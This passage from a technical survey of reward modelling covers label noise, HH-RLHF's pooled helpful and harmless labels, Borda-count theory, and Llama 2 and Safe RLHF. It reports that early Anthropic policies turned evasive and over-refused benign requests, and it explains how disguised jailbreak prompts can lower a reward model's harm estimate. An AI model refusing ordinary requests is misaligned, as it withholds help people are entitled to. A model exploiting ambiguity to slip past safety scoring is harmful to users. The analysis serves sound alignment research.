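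It is hard to see why the effect should reverse direction between robots and chatbots. Wu also does not specify in the methods section whether "smallest margin" means closest to zero or most negative. If it means most negative, the clean model already ranks these pairs opposite to their labels, and flipping the labels should have done even less harm. The result needs replication before anyone uses it to decide which labels to check.

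### When the score rises and the responses do not improve

To test whether bad labels lead to bad choices, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to select the highest-scoring response from samples of increasing size N. The reward model trained on unflipped labels then provided a "gold" score for the selected responses. When this model also made the selection, the gold score rose by 0.335. The gain shrank as the share of flipped labels increased, and was zero at 50%. However, the score each reward model gave its own selections kept rising with N, even for the model trained on half-flipped labels.

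That rise is expected even if the scores are random, because the highest of 64 numbers tends to be larger than the highest of four. For scores drawn from a normal distribution, the best of 64 is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. A rising proxy score therefore shows that selection is happening, but not whether the responses are getting better.

The gold score is also imperfect, because it comes from a model trained on the same dataset. The gain of 0.335 is for a model whose selections are scored by itself or a near-identical model. If the original labels favor length or flattery, the gold model favors them too. The experiment shows that flipping labels makes a reward model's selections differ from those of a model trained on the original labels, but it doesn't measure how much worse people would find the responses.

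Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that flipped labels harm a policy. They trained a language model to write positive film reviews, using an existing sentiment classifier to produce both the labels and the final scores. Reinforcement learning reached an average score of 0.99 with clean labels and 0.78 with 40% of the labels flipped.

### Does noise make reward models favour length?

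Wu reports that the correlation between a response's length and its score grows from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when half the labels are flipped. These numbers are not comparable because the first is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points fit a straight line, and the second appears to be a Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings. The Pearson correlations in the appendix are 0.16 with clean labels, 0.22 with 10% and 20% of labels flipped, 0.29 with 30%, and 0.15 with 50%.

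So reliance on length does seem to grow under moderate noise, though less dramatically. A plausible reason is that length is easy to learn. Nearly every pair provides some evidence about it, whereas learning to spot subtle factual errors takes many examples, and noise reduces the effective number of examples. The 50% result needs a different explanation, since those labels contain no information about whether people like long answers. Any remaining ordering by length must come from the network's initial weights or from chance patterns in training. The appendix attributes the low Pearson correlation at 50% to compressed scores, but shrinking all the scores by the same factor would not change the correlation.

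Suppressing the effect of length on every prompt can cause other errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two methods that weakened the link between length and reward but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators had good reason to prefer the longer response.

### What corrected training can recover

If labels flip at random and a developer knows how often, recovering the original split is simple:

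$$p = \frac{q - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

An observed share of 68% and a flip rate of 20% give (0.68 − 0.2)/0.6, or 80%. Chowdhury and colleagues build the same idea into the training loss. If $\mathcal{L}(c,r)$ is the ordinary loss when the label says that $c$ beat $r$, the corrected version is

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(c,r) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(r,c)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

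Suppose the reward model scores the better response 1 point higher. The ordinary loss is 0.313 on a correct label and 1.313 on a reversed one. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.020 on the correct label and 1.647 on the reversed one. Its average over 80% correct and 20% reversed labels is 0.313, the same as the ordinary loss on clean data. In the film-review experiment, the corrected loss raised the average score from 0.78 to 0.94.

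The method depends on knowing the flip rate. If the true rate is 20% and a developer assumes 30%, the formula turns 68% into 95% and the margin becomes 2.94, more than twice what it should be. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning the rate by cross-validation, but estimates for HH-RLHF vary widely. Wu puts the dataset's baseline noise at 10 to 15%, based on the 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, but that agreement implies an error rate of about 25% if both groups err independently at the same rate. Bukharin and colleagues' method flags 1.2% of the labels as suspect.

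The correction also does not distinguish flipped labels from genuine disagreement. If 32% of people really prefer B, correcting for an assumed 20% flip rate inflates the estimated majority from 68% to 80% and treats a large part of the minority as mistakes.

Bukharin and colleagues assume instead that wrong labels are rare outliers. Their method adds an adjustable term to each label's margin and penalizes its use, which limits how much any single label can influence the model. They applied it to DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. On HH-RLHF, with no artificial flips, the share of responses that a Claude model preferred to those of the starting model rose from 59.9% to 64.1%. But the theoretical guarantee requires the number of wrong labels to grow more slowly than the dataset, so it doesn't cover a steady error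 rate of even 1%.

Errors can also depend on the pair, for example because long responses tire annotators. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from features such as length. On UltraFeedback, with 40% of labels deliberately flipped according to such features, the method predicted the original preference 70.8% of the time, compared with 47.7% for Chowdhury and colleagues' fixed-rate correction. A single rate fails here because some kinds of pair have mostly reversed labels, and no correction for a rate below one half can restore their order. But Xu and colleagues generated the flips with the same type of formula that their method fits, and real annotators' errors are unlikely to follow it so closely. The method also assumes that there is one true human intention, which outside factors corrupt.

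*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, label errors that are more common when the better response is in one position are equivalent to symmetric errors, which are easier to handle. The equivalence holds because which response comes first in a pair is arbitrary. For example, if annotators wrongly reject the better response 20% of the time when it appears second, and never when it appears first, randomizing the order produces a uniform flip rate of 10%.

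Another option is to clean the data. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared HH-RLHF labels with the rankings of eight reward models. All eight rankings contradicted 7% of the labels, and most contradicted a further 19%. Three annotators then re-examined a sample. When all eight models' rankings and most of the annotators' judgments contradicted the original label, the label was a plain mistake in 64% of cases. In one, a user asked for date ideas other than board games, and the chosen response suggested board games again. When the three annotators disagreed, only 2% of cases were mistakes. The other disagreements mostly came from subjective requests or different standards of what counts as helpful or harmful.

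This may explain why removing suspect pairs usually works better than flipping their labels. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods, including one that flags a label when most of six reward models disagree with it. On a safety dataset, removing the flagged pairs raised the trained policy's average score from 6.3 to 8.5, whereas flipping their labels lowered it to 3.2. In another dataset, many flagged pairs had vague prompts that led to poor responses, which flipping a label cannot fix. The scores came from a separate reward model, which may favour cleaning by reward models with similar preferences. *RLTHF* (2025), however, reports a net benefit from flipping the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that disagreed with a reward model trained on that dataset.

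The evidence conflicts even for tasks with checkable answers, where "wrong label" has a clear meaning and corrections ought to work best. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems mostly tolerates 30% wrong rewards. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level. At 50% noise, every corrected algorithm it tested still fell 3.1 to 7.3% short of ordinary training on clean data.

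None of the loss corrections removes an error that most annotators share. In the earlier example, a minority who picked B for its length left A with only 48% of the labels. Correcting for 20% random flips lowers A's share to 46.7%, so the reward model favours the longer response slightly more. A small set of trusted labels could expose the problem, and *CleanRM* (2026) combines a few clean labels with many noisy ones. But someone has to decide which labels are clean. This is easy for a factual error about Lucifer and much harder when the choice is between a long answer and a short one.

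## Helpful and harmless labels in one reward model: the HH-RLHF dataset

Careless annotation and recording errors produce wrong labels that could in principle be corrected. Labels can also conflict when every annotator follows the instructions exactly, because the instructions differ. The best-known example is Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which several of the studies above used. Some of its labels mark the more helpful response and others mark the less harmful one, and Anthropic trained a single reward model on both.

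### Two tasks, one pool

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters, and chose between two responses at every turn. In the helpfulness task, the workers asked for help with any text-based job and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour (red-teaming), for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more *harmful* response. For training, the less harmful response counted as the preferred one. Anthropic largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

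The finished dataset had about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Whichever response a worker chose became part of the conversation. Red-teaming workers chose the more harmful response, so their conversations tended to get worse as they went on, while the helpfulness conversations tended to improve. Anthropic used this design because it wanted to see how far workers could push the models, and because some workers in early trials got confused and made labeling errors when they had to provoke harm but pick the least harmful response. As a result, after the first turn of a red-teaming conversation, the dataset contained few examples of a good way to handle a harmful request.

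The reward model received the conversation and the response but not the task, so the criterion behind each label was formally hidden context.

### Opposed criteria and larger models

To measure the conflict, Anthropic trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, in mixtures ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness. A model trained on only one kind of label scored far below 50% on the other kind, which is about what it would have scored if the two criteria were unrelated. This means that annotators judging one criterion preferred features that annotators judging the other marked down. Refusal is the likeliest example, since it is usually the safe response to a request for help with a robbery but a useless response to a request for a recipe.

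Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels did much better, performing well on both kinds of test. The larger ones were less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture. When Anthropic gave the harmlessness labels ten times their normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. The researchers suggest that the models may first classify the prompt and then score the response by whichever criterion fits, and that larger models classify better.

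They didn't look inside the reward models to check this, but another of their experiments makes it plausible. They recorded a language model's internal activations for each prompt and measured how far these were from the activations for ordinary helpfulness prompts. The best version of this method distinguished red-teaming prompts from helpfulness prompts with an AUROC of about 0.85 using no harmful examples, and 0.94 using ten. The prompt therefore contains most of the information about which criterion the annotator used, even though the criterion was not an input.

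### How the assistant became evasive

The trained policies were less well balanced than the reward model. Earlier in the project, many of them gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

Anthropic attributes this to harmlessness scores being easier to raise than helpfulness scores. To score well on a red-teaming prompt, a policy only has to recognize the harmful request and write something like "I can't answer that." Being helpful takes many different skills. During training, the policy's harmlessness scores rose into the upper tail of the scores in the dataset, while its helpfulness scores stayed in the ordinary range. The drift penalty did little to limit this. Its coefficient was 0.001, a hundredth of $\beta$ in the examples above, and the researchers thought the penalty might have been unnecessary.

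The reward model could tell the two kinds of prompt apart fairly well, so averaging is probably not the cause here. Optimization raised the score that was easier to raise, and the resulting habit spread to prompts that only slightly resembled red-teaming. The data made this worse. Anthropic wanted a "hostage negotiator" that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it, but workers who always picked the more harmful response had produced few conversations from which a model could learn this.

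The researchers partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. They also recommended that others ask workers to choose the best response to a harmful request rather than the worst. Crowdworkers who judged only helpfulness still preferred the policy trained only on helpfulness labels, but that policy was also far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. Anthropic's follow-up, *Constitutional AI* (2022), started from a purely helpful assistant and used no human labels for harm. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting non-evasive assistant to ones trained with the earlier human feedback.

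### Borda count

If the prompt gives no clue to the criterion, the reward model has to combine the conflicting labels somehow. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out how. Take a set of $n$ possible responses, and let $p(a,b)$ be the share of labels that favour $a$ over $b$ when all the annotators, criteria and circumstances are mixed together. The Borda count of $a$ is its average win rate:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

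The sum includes $a$ itself, with $p(a,a) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. In elections, the same rule gives candidates one point each time a voter ranks a rival below them.

They prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss scores $a$ above $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a model that can give any response any score. The result still holds if the loss includes a penalty on squared scores, which keeps the scores finite when a vote is unanimous.

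The reason is fairly simple. At the minimum of the loss, changing any single score no longer helps, so the derivative with respect to each score is zero. Without the penalty, this gives for every response $a$

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$ against all its rivals, and the right side is the number it actually gets. A response with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual wins. The equation constrains only the totals, so the prediction for any one pair can be wrong.

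In one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. Most people prefer A to either alternative, but the reward model ranks B first because B has the highest Borda count (0.60, compared with 0.57 for A and 0.33 for C). Solving the equations gives scores of about 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C. The model therefore predicts that 46% of people prefer A to B, when the true figure is 60%.

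B wins this example because it beats C so heavily, and that result depends on the assumption that pairs are chosen uniformly. Real responses come from language models, which write some kinds of answer much more often than others. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, show that the fitted model then matches each response's average win rate against the mixture of responses the developer sampled. If C makes up more than a quarter of that mixture, B gets the highest score, and if it makes up less, A does. Sampling a bad answer more or less often can therefore change which response scores highest, even when nobody's preferences have changed.

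### The student-aid example in numbers

The college-admissions chatbot from earlier shows what a win rate leaves out. Suppose that reading about the Pell Grant costs 80% of students 1 unit of benefit each, because they can't get the grant and it wastes their time. The other 20% gain 10 units each. On average, mentioning the grant is worth

$$0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 10 = +1.2$$

units per student. But mentioning it still wins only 20% of the comparisons, so its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35, against 0.65 for leaving it out. The grant information would be worth including on average if low-income students gained anything more than 4 units. The labels would look the same whether they gained 4 units or 4,000.

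The result is weaker but still holds if annotators are less decisive. Suppose each student's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula in these units. High-income students then pick the answer with the grant 27% of the time, because they sometimes overlook a loss of 1 unit, and low-income students pick it nearly always. The answer with the grant gets 0.8 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 1, or about 42% of the labels, and the margin against it shrinks from 1.39 to 0.34.

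Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a second formula for Borda count, which shows why information is lost. Each person contributes only the percentile at which they rank the response among all available responses. A response that changes someone's life therefore counts the same as one they find slightly better than the rest, because both rank at the top.

This isn't always a defect. According to the paper, a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and people who knew that intensity counted would have a reason to exaggerate. But Borda count can also reward dishonesty. Suppose three annotators rank A above B above C, and two rank B above C above A. B wins with a Borda count of 0.63, ahead of A's 0.57. If the first three falsely report that they prefer C to B, B falls to 0.43 and A, their favourite, wins.

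### When the ranking matches average benefit

The learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit under two conditions given by Siththaranjan and colleagues. First, hidden context must make each response's value deviate from its average by an independent draw from one shared distribution. Second, the gap between two such draws must be small often enough that a slightly higher average value wins some extra comparisons. Independent draws from one normal distribution satisfy both conditions. A response with a higher average value is then more likely than one with a lower average to beat any given alternative, so its Borda count is also higher.

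This is the usual view of annotators as slightly unreliable instruments, and pooling their labels is reasonable when it is accurate. The student-aid example doesn't fit this view because the value of mentioning the grant varies widely from person to person, while the value of leaving it out is about the same for everyone.

Without a condition like this, no algorithm that learns only from comparisons can guarantee the right order. Suppose option A is worth 0 to everybody. In one world, option B is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half, for an average of +1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, for an average of −1. Half of the people prefer B in both worlds, so the labels are identical and any algorithm must produce the same ranking in each. That ranking is wrong in at least one world, however many labels the developer collects. Honest numerical ratings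 of benefit would solve this problem, because ordinary least-squares regression recovers their average.

### How a cycle disappears

The first section described a cycle of 60/40 majorities that the best-fitting scores turn into a three-way tie. None of the people behind such a cycle needs to be inconsistent. Suppose three annotators rank three responses as follows:

| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
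|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

Two of the three annotators prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Each response is preferred in two thirds of its comparisons with one alternative and one third with the other, so its Borda count is (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 1/2. The reward model gives all three responses the same score, as it would if the annotators had no preferences and chose at random.

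A small change in the population would also break the tie. If 34% of people held the first ranking and 33% held each of the others, X would have a very slight lead. Best-of-N would then choose X whenever all three were candidates, even though 66% of people would prefer Z to X.

Nash learning keeps the cycle by doing without a score. Munos and colleagues train a preference model that takes in both responses and predicts the probability $P$ that a person prefers the first. They then look for a policy that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent:

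$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This is a Nash equilibrium, the solution of a game in which two policies compete to write the preferred response. When the three rankings are equally common, the game is rock-paper-scissors, and the best policy produces each response a third of the time. With the 34/33/33 population, it produces X and Z 34% of the time each and Y 32%, so a small change in the population changes its behaviour only slightly.

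Mixing responses in this way does not protect every minority. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if there are no ties, the equilibrium mixes responses only when no response beats all the others by majority vote. Leaving out the Pell Grant beats mentioning it by 80 to 20, so a Nash policy with no drift penalty would never mention the grant. The paper also proves that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, if people's rankings are drawn from a certain family of random distributions. Real annotators agree on a lot, and how often their preferences form cycles has to be measured separately.

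Some models can represent a cycle with less computation than comparing every pair of responses separately. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give each response several numbers instead of one. Their model predicted cyclic preferences almost perfectly, while Bradley-Terry reward models did no better than guessing. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, add an ordinary score to this representation, which improved results on a standard reward-model benchmark by 1.23% with a small language model. One would expect a modest gain if most of the preferences in the benchmark can be ranked.

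### Hiding the criterion on purpose

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their theory on HH-RLHF, using reward models built on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. With the original labels, they observed what Anthropic had. Most helpfulness prompts were innocent and most harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke harm, so models trained on the combined data identified the type of prompt and applied the matching criterion.

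To hide the criterion fully, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset by the opposite criterion. Some innocent requests now had harmlessness labels and some harmful requests had helpfulness labels, so the prompt no longer revealed which criterion applied. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original annotator, it agreed with the human label 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with their crowdworkers.

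They then trained one reward model on the helpfulness labels, one on the harmlessness labels and one on both. They tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. In each pair, one chatbot had given a safe response and another an unsafe one.

| Training labels | Unsafe response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
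|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 52.4% (98 pairs) | 72.6% |
| Harmless | 3.7% (7 pairs) | 49.5% |
| Combined | 25.1% (47 pairs) | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of its accuracy on helpfulness, but it preferred the unsafe response nearly seven times as often as the model trained only on harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to the averaging their theorem describes, in which the helpfulness labels raise the scores of unsafe responses because those responses are often more helpful.

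That explanation is probably broadly right, but it overstates how strongly the helpful-only model prefers unsafe responses. The model preferred the unsafe response in 98 of 187 pairs, which is indistinguishable from chance. The combined model's rate is close to 28%, the midpoint between the other two models' rates, so the helpfulness labels may mostly have weakened the preference for safe responses rather than created a preference for unsafe ones.

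The harmless-only model scored 49.5% on helpfulness, about chance, while Anthropic's equivalent did far worse than chance. The relabeling probably explains the difference. Anthropic's model was trained on harmlessness labels only for red-teaming prompts, where evasive answers win, so it also favored evasive answers to ordinary requests. The relabeled data included harmlessness labels for innocent requests too, where a refusal has no particular advantage. If this explanation is right, some of the conflict that Anthropic measured came from applying one criterion to the wrong kind of prompt, and the criteria conflict less than the original figures imply.

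### Predicting a range of scores

Developers often don't know what the hidden context is, so Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a way to detect it from the labels. Their method, distributional preference learning, was the forerunner of the mean-and-variance model described earlier. One version outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and predicts that A beats B with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

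where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores. A wide range of likely scores is supposed to mean that a response's value depends on something the model has no access to.

They first tried this on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin toss made an option worth either twice its number or nothing, so its average value was still its number. An ordinary reward model closely followed the Borda count, which gives the best option, with an average value of 1, a win rate of 55%, the same as an option worth 0.45. The distributional models correctly gave a wide range to the options from 0.8 upwards.

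For HH-RLHF, the researchers calculated $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts rather than the spread within each prediction. In the mean-and-variance version, it was 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the combined set. In the ten-score version, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The lower values for the combined set show that the method can detect a hidden criterion. But a single value is hard to interpret, because 0.53 was the result for the combined set in the first version and for harmlessness labels alone in the second.

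The range can also make the reward model more cautious. The researchers ranked responses by the first percentile of their scores, which is $\mu - 2.33s$ for a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. For example, an unsafe response with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 has a first percentile of −1.33. A safe response with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 has a first percentile of −0.20, so it ranks higher despite its lower mean.

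| Reward model trained on combined labels | Unsafe response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, ranked by first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best version preferred the unsafe response in 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the ordinary model, and lost two points of accuracy on helpfulness. The mean-and-variance version improved on the ordinary model by only nine pairs, which could be chance. Both distributional models did somewhat worse than the ordinary one until the researchers added the cautious ranking, so most of the benefit comes from that ranking. Fang and colleagues' objection that comparisons don't fix the overall scale of means and variances doesn't affect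 this method, because doubling the scale doubles every percentile and leaves the ranking unchanged.

Caution works poorly for other kinds of hidden context. In the student-aid example, the value of mentioning the grant ranges from −1 to +10, with a first percentile of −1. Leaving it out is worth 0. A model with the full distribution that ranked responses by their first percentile would therefore leave out the grant, even though mentioning it is better on average. Penalizing disagreement blocks responses that are helpful but dangerous, but it also blocks responses that mildly annoy most people and that a minority badly needs. A developer has to know which case applies, and can't tell from a wide range of scores.

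### Partly visible, partly hidden

Pooling helpful and harmless labels looks fairly successful in Anthropic's results, but looks like a source of jailbreaks in Siththaranjan and colleagues' results. The two findings are compatible if the reward model's estimate of which criterion applies varies from prompt to prompt.

Suppose that annotators judging helpfulness would choose the unsafe response to some request 80% of the time, and annotators judging harmlessness would choose it 10% of the time. Let $q$ be the probability, given everything in the prompt, that a label came from the harmlessness task. A well-calibrated reward model then predicts that the unsafe response wins with probability

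$$0.8\,(1-q) + 0.1\,q = 0.8 - 0.7q$$

If the prompt is an obvious provocation and $q$ is 0.9, the unsafe response is preferred 17% of the time, which gives the safe response a margin of 1.59. If someone disguises the same request as an ordinary one and $q$ falls to 0.2, the unsafe response is preferred 66% of the time and leads by 0.66. The preference flips when $q$ is about 0.43. Under the drift penalty with $\beta$ at 0.1, even that smaller margin of 0.66 would multiply the ideal policy's odds of giving the unsafe response by about 760.

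Most prompts in HH-RLHF closely resemble either ordinary requests for help or red-teaming attempts. A capable reward model therefore learns something close to a context-dependent objective and keeps much of both criteria. The labels average out only when the prompt is ambiguous, and jailbreaks are often designed to be ambiguous. For example, one test prompt asks for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign, which combines a format that a helpfulness worker might request with content that a red-teamer might.

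The 25.1% figure comes from a dataset in which the researchers had removed the prompt's clues, so it does not estimate how often a reward model trained on Anthropic's original labels would prefer an unsafe response. That rate could well be lower. It could also rise as people get better at disguising requests, because they can search for prompts that push $q$ below the threshold. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored fixed responses and did not train a policy, so their experiment does not show how much of the preference for unsafe responses would remain after reinforcement learning. Anthropic did train policies on pooled labels and had the opposite problem, because those policies refused too much.

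Anthropic knew which task each label came from, so it could have given the reward model the criterion as an input or trained a separate model for each criterion. Neither option is available when one annotator takes the instruction "choose the better response" to mean the more helpful response and another takes it to mean the safer one.

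## Separate models for helpfulness and safety: Llama 2 and Safe RLHF

A developer who knows which criterion each annotator used doesn't have to pool the labels. Two systems from 2023 used separate sets of labels and separate networks for helpfulness and safety. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) describes Meta's family of openly released chat models, and *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) describes a system built at Peking University. Reinforcement learning needs one number per response, so both teams had to combine the two scores to train the policy.

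### Llama 2's switch

Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between two responses, following either helpfulness guidelines or safety guidelines. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because Anthropic had found that the two sometimes conflict. *Llama 2* argues that separate models also make reward modeling easier, since a single model would have to learn both which response is better and how to recognize adversarial prompts.

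Meta did not fully separate the training data for the two models. It trained the helpfulness model on all its helpfulness comparisons plus an equal amount of data from the safety and open-source sets, and about 10% of the safety model's data was helpfulness comparisons. On the helpfulness test set, the helpfulness model got 63.2% of pairs right and the safety model 56.2%. The gap was smaller on the safety test set, where the safety model got 64.5% right and the helpfulness model 62.8%. Anthropic's single-criterion models had scored far below chance on the other criterion. Meta's models probably avoided this because each was trained on both kinds of data.

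Before reinforcement learning, Meta tagged the prompts that might draw an unsafe response. With $R_s$ and $R_h$ as the safety and helpfulness scores, each between 0 and 1, the combined score is

$$R_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if the prompt is tagged or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Meta then converted this score to log-odds, rescaled it to a standard spread and subtracted the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. The table applies the rule to made-up scores.

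| Prompt | Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I make a bomb?" (tagged) | Refusal | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| "How do I make a bomb?" (tagged) | Instructions | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| "How do I clean my bathroom?" (untagged) | Sensible advice | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "How do I clean my bathroom?" (untagged) | Advice to mix bleach and ammonia | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
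| "How do I clean my bathroom?" (untagged) | Refusal | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

On the tagged prompt, only the safety score counts, so the refusal wins even though it is useless. On the untagged prompt, the sensible advice gets its helpfulness score. The advice to mix bleach and ammonia, which produces toxic gas, gets its safety score because that score is below 0.15.

The last two rows show a weakness in the rule. The dangerous advice outranks the refusal, 0.08 to 0.05, because the rule compares the advice's safety score with the refusal's helpfulness score as if they were on the same scale. The combined score also jumps at the threshold. If the safety model had scored the dangerous advice 0.16 instead of 0.08, the advice's combined score would have been 0.70.

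On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. When it misses an unsafe response to an untagged prompt, that response is rewarded for helpfulness with no safety penalty, so the rule relies heavily on the tags.

### Two labels for every pair

Dai and colleagues had annotators judge the same pairs of responses by both criteria. The annotators first marked each response as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, privacy violations and self-harm. They then ranked the responses separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. For a question about how to become a serial killer, an annotator could rank a detailed answer as more helpful and a refusal as more harmless, without having to decide which criterion mattered more.

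In Safe RLHF, annotators agreed with one another on 69.00% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of safety comparisons, but on 61.65% when asked for a single overall preference. If chance agreement is 50%, the kappas are 0.38, 0.33 and 0.23. The research team also spot-checked the labels and approved at least 90% of the separate ones but less than 80% of the overall ones.

Annotators disagreed on 38% of pairs when judging overall preference, 31% when judging only helpfulness, and 33% when judging only safety. Some of the overall disagreement probably came from annotators weighing the criteria differently, but most of it remained when they judged one criterion at a time, so everything in the earlier sections about split votes applies to both the helpfulness and the safety labels.

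The helpfulness labels trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. The safety labels trained a *cost model*, whose score $c$ is higher for more harmful responses. If $y_w$ is the more harmful response in a pair and $y_l$ the less harmful one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log\sigma\big(c(x,y_w) - c(x,y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w\, c(x,y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l\, c(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $s$ is +1 for a response marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The first term is the usual comparison. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it.

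Those two terms also fix the zero point, which comparisons within a prompt leave arbitrary. Zero then means the same thing for every prompt, which is necessary for setting a limit on cost.

### A limit and its price

Dai and colleagues wanted a policy that is as helpful as possible and never produces a response with a cost above zero. No training method can guarantee that for every possible response, so they limited the average cost instead:

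$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

The constant $d$ sets how strict the limit is. It was 0 in the first round of training. In the next two it was 3, so the average cost had to be −3 or lower.

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a price. It introduces a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, which is how much reward a response must earn to make up for one extra unit of cost. With $J_R$ for the average reward and $J_C$ for the average cost plus $d$, the problem becomes

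$$\min_\pi \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \big[-J_R + \lambda J_C\big]$$

The policy tries to make the expression in brackets small, and the multiplier tries to make it large. If the policy breaches the limit, $J_C$ is positive and a higher $\lambda$ makes the expression larger. If the policy is within the limit, $J_C$ is negative and a lower $\lambda$ does. Training alternates between the two:

1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score them.
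2. The algorithm adjusts the policy to favour responses with a high $r - \lambda c$. It divides this by $1 + \lambda$, so that a large multiplier doesn't inflate the total.
3. It updates the multiplier, using a running average of the cost:

$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda_{\text{old}} + \alpha\, \lambda_{\text{old}}\, J_C$$

In the first round, $\lambda$ started at 1 and the step size $\alpha$ was 0.01. If the average cost is 2, above the limit of zero, $\ln\lambda$ rises by 0.02 and $\lambda$ becomes 1.02. If the cost stayed at 2, $\lambda$ would double in about 25 updates. If the cost were −2 instead, $\lambda$ would take about 50 updates to halve, because each change in $\ln\lambda$ is proportional to $\lambda$ and so shrinks as $\lambda$ falls.

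The value of $\lambda$ can change which response training favours. Suppose a detailed but risky response A has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a cautious response B has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. At $\lambda = 0.25$, A scores 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and B scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so training favours A. At $\lambda = 1$, A scores 1 and B scores 3, so training favours B. The two scores are equal at $\lambda = 0.5$.

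### What the separation gained

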